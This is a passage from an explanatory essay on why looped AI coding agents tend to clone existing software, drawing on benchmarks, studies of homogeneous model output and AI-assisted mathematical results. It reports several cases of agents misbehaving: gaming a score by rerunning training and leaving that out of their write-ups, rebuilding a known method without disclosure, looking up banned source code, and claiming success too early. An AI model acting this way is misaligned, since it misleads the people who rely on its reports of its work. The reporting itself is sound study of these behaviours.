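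Anthropic's and Cursor's engineers both had trouble with agents that announced success too early, and they built harnesses that made the agents keep working. ProgramBench's first results came from a deliberately simple harness that accepted the first submission, so they provide little evidence of what the same models could do in a loop. MirrorCode's harness was also simple, but its agents could see failing tests and had the budget to keep fixing the failures.

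Working longer does not make up for every difference between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per ProgramBench task and cost $27 on average, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, but it nearly solved only 1.6% of the tasks, compared with 3.0% for Opus 4.7. Giving the same model more rounds is a better way to measure the effect of working longer.

### What more rounds add

Anthropic ran that experiment in July 2026 on the 166 ProgramBench tasks that it kept. Each task had five rounds, and an agent worked for up to 1 million tokens in each round. After the first round, a new agent with an empty context window continued from the code the previous agent had left. The scores are the average share of hidden tests passed.

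| Model | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84% | 93% |

For each model, the extra rounds removed at least half of the remaining failures. Four more rounds with Opus 4.8 helped more than a single round with its successor, Opus 5. The agents never saw the hidden tests, so they made these gains by comparing their programs with the original and with the documentation. This is good evidence that restarting an agent helps even when nobody tells it what is wrong.

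The experiment does not show why restarting helps. An agent that starts again gets an empty context window, a fresh look at the code and up to another million tokens. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a single agent that used the same total number of tokens in one long session with compaction. If that agent did equally well, the benefit would come from the larger token budget, not the restarts.

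These averages don't measure how many programs were solved. If an agent passed exactly 93% of the tests on every task, none of the tasks would count as solved or even nearly solved. The averages also aren't directly comparable to the scores from May, because Anthropic left out tasks and tests that the original program failed.

Anthropic also tried running several agents at once. A team of five reached an average pass rate of 60% on the hidden tests 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. Asynchronous subagents were slower than the team at first but finished with the highest score. Both arrangements used more tokens than a single agent. Lin's first group of twenty equal agents had barely outperformed two or three, so the team's speedup is an improvement, though far less than fivefold.

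### ProgramBench scores since May

The score of zero lasted less than a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026), who co-wrote the ProgramBench paper, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task to be solved. It succeeded at two levels of reasoning effort, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

By September, agents could probably rebuild a small share of the programs completely. Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, reports a score of 7.00% in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), with a margin of 1.81 percentage points. The score appears to be for ProgramBench. The margin matches the standard error for a model that solves 14 of 200 tasks, which is √(0.07 × 0.93 / 199) = 1.81%.

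Scores for Anthropic's Fable models are also hard to interpret. When safety filters block a request to one of these models, a less capable Claude model may answer instead. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5 a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. This may be because investigating a compiled program, as the task requires, can look like a search for security flaws. Vals AI also ran Fable 5.1 with two older models as fallbacks, so the 7% may partly reflect their work.

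Training on the same kind of task may also explain some of the improvement since May. Yang and colleagues note that their method for building the benchmark could also produce training data. In October, *ProgramGym* (2026) presented training environments for agents that reproduce programs. Such training could make an agent much better at finding out what an existing program does, but that skill is of little use when there is no program to examine.

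### What the rebuilt code looks like

The tests in both benchmarks check only what a program does, so an agent can choose how to structure its code. Yang and colleagues compared the structure of the agents' code with that of the original programs, including only the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests.

The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and only 15% were longer than the program they copied. They also had fewer files, with a median of 3 instead of 15. Most agents put all their code in or near the top-level folder.

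Several things could make the copies shorter. Some lack features, since a program could be included in the comparison while failing a quarter of its tests. The originals were mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++, while agents chose Python, which usually takes fewer lines, in 36% of all runs. An original program may also contain code for old systems or rare errors that no test reaches. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the agents found a more concise way to do the same job.

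The agents also divided their code into fewer functions, which are named blocks of code. Opus 4.7 wrote a median of 39, compared with 133 in the originals. The agents' functions also tended to be longer, but this difference was smaller. Opus 4.7's averaged 29 lines, compared with 25 in the originals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's were 62% longer than those in the programs it copied.

Three files can be reasonable for a program of about a thousand lines. Putting code in so few files would cause more trouble in a large program that several people maintain. In an interview with Snorkel AI, which develops data for training and testing models, Yang said that a model could score 80% by writing everything in single Python files. He called that a meaningful achievement but said "we can ask more out of the models."

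Some agents barely revised their code. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in one step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Sonnet 4.6 worked more gradually and made an average of 18 changes to existing files. These figures are for particular models from early 2026, and a loop would make even GPT 5.4 return to its code.

By contrast, Cursor's agents produced a huge codebase for FastRender. In both cases, the checks didn't reward code that people could easily change. The checks didn't measure speed either, so a ProgramBench agent could get full marks with a program hundreds of times slower than the original.

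### How much of it is memory

Every ProgramBench program is open source, and Epoch AI acknowledges that models have probably seen the originals of MirrorCode's target programs in training too. An agent that can't open the source code might still have memorized it. When Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access in a separate trial, some looked up the original code despite instructions not to cheat.

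Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results, although it may have contributed.

The successes are stronger evidence than the failures. If an agent can rebuild a program whose code the model doesn't seem to remember, memorized code can't be necessary. Agents may have failed on famous programs, which models are most likely to memorize, because those programs are often large. A screen for memorized code can also miss other kinds of knowledge. For example, a model may have learned from manuals and forum posts that the calendar utility skips 11 days in 1752 without remembering any of the program's code.

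To make memorized code less useful, ProgramBench required agents in one experiment to use a different programming language from the original program's. If the agents had mainly been reciting code, all of their scores should have fallen. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other four models hardly changed. One explanation for the improvement is that the rule pushed agents towards Python, which they used in 51% of these runs, up from 36%.

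The two drops could mean that the Opus models had relied on remembered code, or only that they were worse at the remaining languages. The stable scores don't rule out memory either, because a model that remembers a Go program may be able to translate it. Bun's agents translated code this way, although they had the original. Changing the language therefore shows whether a model depends on the exact text of a program, but not whether it remembers how the program works. The same applies to MirrorCode's use of Ada, which has much less public code than Go.

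The language and structure of the rebuilt programs give another reason to doubt that agents were copying line by line. Even when agents could choose any language, half of the runs used a different one from the original. A program with 39 functions can't be a close transcription of an entire original with 133, though parts of it could be.

These results make word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation for most of the successes. They don't show how much agents benefit from having read about a program or others like it. Epoch AI expects the abilities it measured to carry over to programs the models have never seen. A company could test this with an internal tool whose code, manual and output had never been public. If agents rebuilt it about as well as a public program of similar size and difficulty, prior knowledge of the specific program would matter little. The agents might still depend on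 knowing similar programs, since most internal tools resemble some public one.

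## Why looped agents tend to reproduce existing products

Looped agents have rebuilt Bun, nearly all of gotree and a good part of a C compiler. When Huntley asked one for a new programming language, most of what he got was Go. There are four main reasons to expect this pattern:

1. A loop advances only where a check can tell better from worse, and existing products come with checks.
2. Models know existing products from training.
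3. Where a specification leaves a choice open, models tend to fill the gap with the most common option.
4. People choose famous targets, because success is easy to recognize and copying pays.

These premises support the conclusion that looped agents will tend to reproduce existing products. Each describes something that could produce some of that tendency by itself, so refuting one premise would weaken the conclusion without overturning it.

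### Existing products come with checks

Briefly's *'Ralph Wiggum' loop prompts Claude to vibe-clone software*, a summary of an article in The Register, quotes Huntley's description of a loop that runs "until it dreams up the correct answer". For a clone, the correct answer is whatever the original does. In MirrorCode, according to Epoch AI, the original program, its documentation and the example tests together form a precise specification. Someone who wants a new kind of calendar utility has no original program, documentation or example tests to start from.

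An agent whose changes are good more often than bad, though, will improve a product even if nothing checks its work. Suppose 60% of its changes make the product one point better and 40% make it one point worse. If the loop keeps every change, 100 passes gain 20 points on average. A perfect check would discard the bad changes and raise the gain to 60 points.

Now suppose the product is unfamiliar, and the agent's changes are bad as often as good. Without a check, the loop gains nothing on average, however long it runs, but with a perfect check it still gains 50 points in 100 passes. A check therefore matters most when the agent's judgment is least reliable, as is likely with a new design.

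Developers can also write tests for a program that nobody has built, and some goals, such as making a program faster, can be checked without an existing product to compare against. But a test for a new product checks whether the program follows a decision that somebody has already made. Suppose a developer wants a comment section that discourages arguments and decides that people must wait ten minutes before replying. A test can confirm that the site enforces the delay, but finding out whether it prevents any arguments would take real users and perhaps several weeks. That is too long to wait for each result when a loop makes dozens of attempts in a night.

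The premise that agent loops copy existing products more easily than they design new ones therefore holds in a weaker form. Loops progress fastest where a check is quick, easy to run, and hard to pass with faulty software. An existing product is the easiest source of such a check, but not the only one.

### Models already know the products

For a well-known product, a model's training data may include code, manuals, tutorials, bug reports and complaints, all of which help show what the product should do. This is presumably how Anthropic's agent derived more than 200 features from a five-word request for a clone of claude.ai.

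The agents probably succeed only rarely by recalling code word for word, but the claim that they copy existing products more easily than they design new ones doesn't depend on such recall. General knowledge of a kind of product also helps, as it did with the C compiler's textbook architecture.

A stronger objection is that new products also draw on knowledge of existing ones. VisiCalc's designers needed to know what a ledger was, and a model that has read about ledgers, spreadsheets and thousands of other tools should be well placed to combine them. Familiarity therefore explains why clones are easy, but not why new designs would be hard. It makes agents tend toward clones only because it helps them more with a clone than with a new design.

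CURSED can't show how strong this effect is, because Huntley asked for a language like Go. Requests that name no product are a better test of what a model does by default.

### Models fill gaps with common choices

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied requests of this kind, which have many good answers. The researchers collected about 26,000 of them from real chatbot conversations and picked 100 for their main experiments. They asked each model each question 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of random variation, and reported detailed results for 25 models.

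To compare the answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, models most often compared it to a river.

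Any two answers to the same question will share a topic and some vocabulary, so 0.2 is too low a baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some sameness remains after this correction, but much less than the comparison with 0.2 suggested.

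The two papers also allow a rough test of whether the models are interchangeable. For each question, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 would have appeared if the models were interchangeable. If each model had kept to its own ideas, all 50 answers would have come from one model. The models' ideas therefore overlap, but the models can still be partly told apart by their answers.

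Time metaphors show the sameness most clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor for time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and a sculptor, the next most common, in 18.4%. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. The remaining answers were spread over many rarer ideas. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these percentages probably overstate how predictable models are in general.

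Neither study compares the models with people, who have also long called time a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Why the common choice wins

A language model learns to give likely continuations of a text, so it starts with some preference for common options. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that later training strengthens this preference. Developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and if raters prefer familiar wording, the model learns to produce more of it.

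To test this, they used a public set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness score. They then measured how probable each answer was according to a base model, which is a model without the later training. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, even though it was no more correct. The strength of this bias, which the paper calls α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias.

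The effect on the trained model follows from a short formula. If several answers are equally good, then after training

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which increases the lead of whichever answer was already ahead.

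Suppose a base model would give a web page a white background 60% of the time and a dark one 40% of the time, and raters consider them equally good. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, γ is 7. Raising both probabilities to the seventh power and rescaling them to add up to 100% increases the white background's probability from 60% to 94%, even though raters had only a mild preference for the familiar option. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the paper estimated α from the average probability per token, not from the probability of a whole answer.

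A model can still produce less common options if the prompt asks for several at once. In *Verbalized Sampling*, a model repeatedly asked for a joke about coffee kept telling the one about the coffee that got mugged. When asked for five jokes with a probability for each, it produced five different ones. On creative writing tasks, requests of this form raised measured diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The probabilities may not matter, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that simply asking for all the answers works about as well or better.

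### Web pages that look alike

Most of this evidence comes from jokes, poems and short advertisements. Web pages are closer to what looped agents build, but the evidence about them is less systematic. Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, a plugin with instructions for designing pages, tells Claude never to use "generic AI-generated aesthetics". Its examples include the fonts Inter, Roboto and Arial, purple gradients on white backgrounds, and predictable layouts. Anthropic probably forbids these because Claude tends to choose them.

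Sahan, in *How Claude Skills Improve Your Frontend Workflow*, attributes the look to "distributional convergence", meaning that models trained on the internet drift towards the most common design patterns. Berkowitz, in *How Claude's Skills Transform AI-Generated Frontend Design*, summarizes a post by Anthropic on the subject and similarly writes of "default convergence". Neither gives measurements. The explanation fits the fonts well, since Arial has been widespread for decades, but it fits the purple gradients less well because most web pages don't have one. Purple gradients may be common in the code examples that models learn from, or later training may have favored them.

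Banning a model's usual choices can also produce a new default. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* quotes the instructions behind Claude Design, another Anthropic product. Their list of overused fonts again includes Inter, Roboto and Arial, but also Fraunces, a decorative font that the plugin's list doesn't mention. One explanation is that Claude picked Fraunces too often when told to avoid the usual fonts.

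### Twenty open choices

A preference for common options in individual choices can make a whole product conventional. Suppose a specification for a comment section leaves 20 choices open, such as the order of the comments, the font and the format of each comment's age. Suppose also that the agent takes the common option 95% of the time, independently for each choice. On average, the finished product will depart from the common options once. In 36% of runs, it won't depart from them at all (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and it will depart five or more times in only about one run in 400.

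The result depends heavily on the percentage. If the share were 85%, as with the river, instead of 95%, the average product would have three departures, and only 4% of runs would have none. Real choices also affect one another. For example, an agent that has chosen a dark background will probably choose light text. But even at 85%, most of the product would be what anyone would expect.

Developers often want a product that resembles existing ones. Readers already know how to use a comment section with the usual layout, so an unusual choice needs a reason. A new design may need only a few well-chosen departures from existing products.

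A random change to an existing product seldom produces a coherent design. For example, a comment section designed to help moderators find unanswered comments might list the oldest unanswered comment first, show how overdue a reply is instead of when the comment was posted, and leave out the "like" button. These choices make sense together because they serve the same purpose. If an agent happened to make only the first change, ordinary readers would have to scroll past years of old comments to reach today's.

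Under the 95% assumption, all three would appear together in at most one run in 8,000 (0.05³). The chance would be lower than that because the 5% covers every uncommon option, not just the useful one. If the combination did appear, a check that compared the page with ordinary comment sections would count it as three mistakes.

Writing a better specification helps, but it moves the design work to the developer. A developer who asks for a page for moderators will get fewer of the usual choices, and one who specifies all three features will get them. The agent still makes the choices that the specification leaves open, including all those the developer never thought of. In an unattended loop, the agent's first choice becomes part of the code that later passes build on.

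### People choose targets they can recognize

People decide what to build, and in 2026 many of them decided to copy something. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the website decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it was closing. Its members reconstructed the source code of video games from the finished programs. In the strictest form, called matching decompilation, the new code has to compile into exactly the same program as the original. A moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years.

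The site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could speed up the process significantly with the right guidance and code reviews. But people with AI subscriptions had begun to take over unfinished projects, have agents complete them, and rush out barely working versions of the games. Encounter wrote that this had broken the community. The site had displayed each project's progress as a percentage, which motivated people when every fraction of a percent took human effort, but Encounter wrote that some people now "just want to burn tokens to make number go up."

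This case supports two of the premises. Matching decompilation suits a loop because it has a nearly perfect check, and people wanted those particular games for reasons that no new game could satisfy. According to Koebler, speedrunners search the code for glitches that let them finish faster, modders want to change the game, and archivists want to recreate code that may be lost. Others want to run an old console game on a PC.

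In the same week, clones of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office that mostly worked spread online. The originals cost hundreds of dollars a year, so the appeal of a free copy was obvious. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that the software engineers he spoke to were all saying the subscription software business was dying. This was an impression from conversations at the height of the excitement.

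Cloning had been part of the loop's appeal since the June 2025 meetup. The Register later published an article on Ralph with a headline, as reproduced by Briefly, about using Claude to "vibe-clone" software. Cloning is easier to explain to readers than CURSED.

Copying was also lucrative before agents could write programs. 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever* describes companies that release mobile imitations of popular computer and console games, often before the original developers can release their own. Its main example is the French company Voodoo, which has faced several accusations of making copycat games and did not respond to a request for comment. Goldman Sachs reportedly invested $200 million in Voodoo in 2018, and a deal with Tencent in 2020 valued it at $1.4 billion. Not all of that value came from imitations, but the demand for them clearly doesn't depend on what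 language models can easily build.

### How a demonstration can mislead

If people mostly ask for clones and mostly notice clones, successful clones will outnumber successful new designs even if agents are equally good at both. Suppose developers ask agents for 100 clones and 100 new designs, and 50 of each turn out well. Outsiders can recognize 40 of the good clones from a short video because they know the originals. They recognize only 5 of the good new designs, since the others take a week of use to appreciate. Clones then make up 40 of the 45 successes that people hear about, or 89%.

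Much of the evidence about looped agents comes from demonstrations that people chose to publish, so selection bias is probably large. Benchmarks have a similar bias. MirrorCode and ProgramBench use existing programs to make automatic scoring possible, so their results can't show how the same agents would do with an original product.

People's choice of targets can't explain all of the copying. The model also supplied something familiar when a person left a choice open. Nobody asked for a river or a purple gradient, and Carlini didn't ask for a compiler with LLVM's vocabulary, although he did specify some of its structure.

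### Human designers copy too

Perhaps the most serious objection to the argument is that it applies equally to people. Programmers also work faster with a good test suite, know existing products, and fall back on conventions. If they still design new things, these traits can't be what prevents agents from doing so.

David Jansson and Steven Smith published the best-known experiments on the subject in *Design Fixation* (1991). They asked student and professional engineers to produce as many designs as they could for simple products, including a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind cooks and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. One group received the task with a drawing of a possible solution, presented as an illustration of the required format, while a control group received only the task. Jansson and Smith found what they called design fixation, a "blind adherence to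 a set of ideas or concepts".

People who had seen the drawing borrowed from it, including features that broke the rules of the task. The clearest case was the coffee cup, where the instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces but the example had them. According to EdrawSoft's *Design fixation*, an outline of the paper, the researchers counted designs that would leak, designs with straws and designs with mouthpieces. Telling participants to avoid the faulty features did not remove the effect. It also appeared in the experiment with professional engineers, 13 volunteers from a large company in Texas. That is a small group, but later researchers have found fixation many times with the same tasks.

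The later studies suggest that what designers already know strongly affects whether they fixate on an example. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* reviews experiments by Purcell and colleagues in which people fixated only on examples that used principles from their own field. Mechanical engineers copied features that industrial designers did not. Nobody has shown that models behave the same way, but if they do, their broad training could be a disadvantage, because few examples would fall outside their expertise.

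*Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* also considers why people copy examples. They may unconsciously conform to the example, or the example may make some ideas more likely to come to mind, so that those ideas turn up more often in any sample of designs. The second explanation would apply to a language model almost unchanged, and human and machine fixation would then differ only in degree.

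Instructions seem to have a limited effect on both people and models. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, had 12 teams of master's students work on three of the 1991 problems, and found that teaching them about fixation reduced the number of features they copied. But *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, an experiment with 303 participants, notes that researchers still disagree about how much instructions matter. Schaeffer and colleagues prompted models for startling imagery or for something other than the obvious metaphor. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise.

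### Many designers or one model

When many companies need a design, a group of human designers can produce more variety than a single model, even if no individual designer is more original than the model. Suppose 100 companies each hire a different designer, and every designer makes their own favorite choice 95% of the time. If the designers have different favorites, the products will still differ. If all 100 companies instead use the same model, and it also makes its favorite choice 95% of the time, about 95 of the products will share that choice. With more variety, companies can learn from the market which choices people like.

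Switching between models may not restore much of that variety, since Jiang and colleagues found substantial overlap between models from different companies. But human designers also share training and fashions. Many websites looked alike before language models wrote any, and the models learned from those websites.

People also keep using what they build. A developer who reads their own comment section every day may come to hate its most conventional feature and replace it. An agent in a loop works on the product only until the check passes, and its only feedback comes from that check. This difference comes from how people run the agents, and a loop that included months of real use would narrow it.

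This evidence suggests that individual models and individual designers both tend to reproduce existing products, though to different degrees. The size of the difference is unknown because none of these studies gave people and models the same design task. The difference is larger between one model that answers everybody and a crowd of designers with different backgrounds.

### Which causes belong to the model

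Two of the four premises are about the model, and two are about the setting in which people use it. A remedy for one kind of cause may do nothing about the other.

| Premise | Concerns | What would weaken the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Existing products come with checks | Setting | A check that needs no original |
| Models know existing products | Model | More information about the new product |
| Models fill gaps with common choices | Model | Training or prompts that bring out other options |
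| People choose famous targets | Setting | Different requests |

The causes also interact, as the moderators' comment section shows. Suppose somebody writes a perfect check for that section, which accepts a page only if it has all three unusual features. If the agent produces each feature 5% of the time and starts afresh on every pass, the loop will still need 8,000 passes on average to produce a page the check accepts.

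Now suppose the check can detect each feature separately, and the loop keeps any it finds. The average falls to about 36 passes with the same model. But whoever writes that check would have to know in advance that each feature was worth keeping, including the ones that seem like mistakes until the others are in place. A model that proposed all three together would not need this help, though the loop would still need a way to identify the result as good.

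## New results when the goal is a score

A loop can recognize a good page for moderators only if somebody has first decided what such a page looks like. Other goals are easier to judge because they have a score, a number that ranks candidates without comparing them to an existing solution. If a developer wants a program that sorts a million numbers as fast as possible, the score is the running time, which can rank even a program that works in a way nobody has thought of. AI systems with a score to beat or an exact test to pass have produced new results, but with far more success in mathematics than in machine-learning research.

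### Matching a program and beating a number

If p is the agent's program, the two kinds of goal look like this:

```
match this program:  find p such that p(x) = r(x) for every input x
beat this number:    find p such that s(p) > b
```

In the first line, r is the reference program. It has to exist before the agent starts, and a perfect result is another program that behaves like r. In the second line, s is the score and b is the best score anyone has reached, so an agent that copies the best existing solution scores exactly b and fails.

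A mathematical proof also fits the second line. It scores 1 if every step is valid and 0 otherwise. For an open problem, b is 0 because nobody has a valid proof. Unless people have overlooked an earlier proof, any valid proof is the first in history, which makes it H-creative in Boden's terms.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves programs according to a score, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, divide the work between a person, who defines what counts as better, and the system, which works out how to get there. The person supplies a scoring function and a starting program, with comments that mark which parts may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. The harness then repeats five steps:

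1. It picks a parent program from a store of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model replies with blocks of code to remove and blocks to put in their place.
4. The harness makes the changes and runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. It adds the new program and its score to the store.

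When the harness returns to the first step, it favors programs with high scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper about the system, compares this to natural selection. But the harness doesn't always build on the current best program. The store's design draws on two older methods, one that keeps the best program of each of several types and another that develops separate populations that only occasionally mix. An unusual program with a mediocre score can therefore survive long enough for later changes to improve it. Huntley's loop keeps no such alternatives, since each pass builds on a single current version.

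The harness can also save computing time by giving each new program small, easy tests first and dropping programs that do badly. Google's earlier system, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from a model, so each test had to be quick. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it is practical to spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single program.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's procedure works for complex numbers and was the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

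The saving grows with matrix size because the procedure also works on blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices uses it at five nested levels, which takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. Novikov and colleagues note that people already knew procedures with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those don't work on blocks.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-step procedure indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such procedures. It started from a standard search method. In one example, 15 successive changes altered how the program chose its starting values, added random noise and measured its errors. Adding noise is common in such searches, but the resulting procedure was new.

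The number of multiplications alone would have been a poor score, because it stays at 49 until it becomes 48. The scoring function also measured how often the search reached its best number from different random starting points. A search program that reaches 49 from 6 of 100 starts scores higher than one that reaches it from 3, even though neither breaks the record. The evaluation also rounded every entry to a whole or half number, so that a procedure could not pass by being almost correct.

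Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as one from 0.380926 to 0.380924, and a score alone can't show whether such a difference matters.

Some of Google's engineering tasks combined a score with a reference. For example, AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for Google's AI chips, and the new circuit had to do exactly what the old one did.

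### What followed AlphaEvolve

*AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, September 2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found mathematical structures that strengthen results about how hard certain problems are to solve even approximately. Other developers built open-source versions of AlphaEvolve. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the method doesn't depend on Google's own software.

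This approach depends on people who can write a good scoring function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led the system to valid solutions. Some of their requirements became clear only after they had seen early results. For a few matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues also got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

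### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. The best arrangement known, a rescaled grid, gave roughly n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement.

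On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, shortened it and commented on it.

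Counting pairs in small arrangements would probably never have led to this result. If C is 1, for example, the new formula overtakes the old one only when n has more than 10³⁰ digits. The model had to reason about arrangements too large for any computer to draw, and the proof could be checked only by following its reasoning. OpenAI says it hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a harness to search through proof strategies. The result is therefore evidence about what models can discover, rather than about agent loops.

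The proof applies known tools from algebraic number theory to a geometric question where nobody expected them. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Arul Shankar, a number theorist whom OpenAI quotes, sees the proof as evidence that models can have original and ingenious ideas. Both views of the proof's originality can be true, because combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way is one of Boden's kinds of creativity.

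### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two neighboring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

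In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

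The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check part of this by hand. The last of the map's three formulas is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at the second point gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, matching the last coordinate of (−1/4, 0, 0).

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the verification extremely quick but considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the example. The map uses three polynomials, and a general polynomial of the same degree has 120 coefficients, so there are 360 to adjust, while up to 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once. Mathematicians have since used geometry to explain much of this apparent coincidence. The conjecture remains open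 in two dimensions.

People chose both problems, but neither answer was available to copy. The two results therefore show that models can help produce something new when an exact check exists, but not how often this happens. OpenAI, for example, had tried its model on a whole collection of Erdős's problems.

### Epoch AI's invention test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test in which agents had a score to beat and still made little progress. The agents had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Post-training is the stage in which developers improve a language model after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI then compared any gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a paper that the models had never seen.

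GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are chips used to train models) and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15% at similar running times. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its method produced none.

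Both agents also gamed the score. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its own.

Two newer models, whose training had probably included the SDPO paper, came out before Epoch AI finished the write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the paper's result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Lacking the right idea therefore can't fully explain the original failures.

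This test used only one target paper, so its percentages are weak evidence about invention in general. *ResearchGym* (2026) provides some support with a similar test that withheld the methods of several published papers. An agent running GPT-5 beat the starting method in only 1 of 15 evaluations, although one of its runs outperformed the solution in a paper that a leading conference had highlighted.

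### Two unpublished research questions

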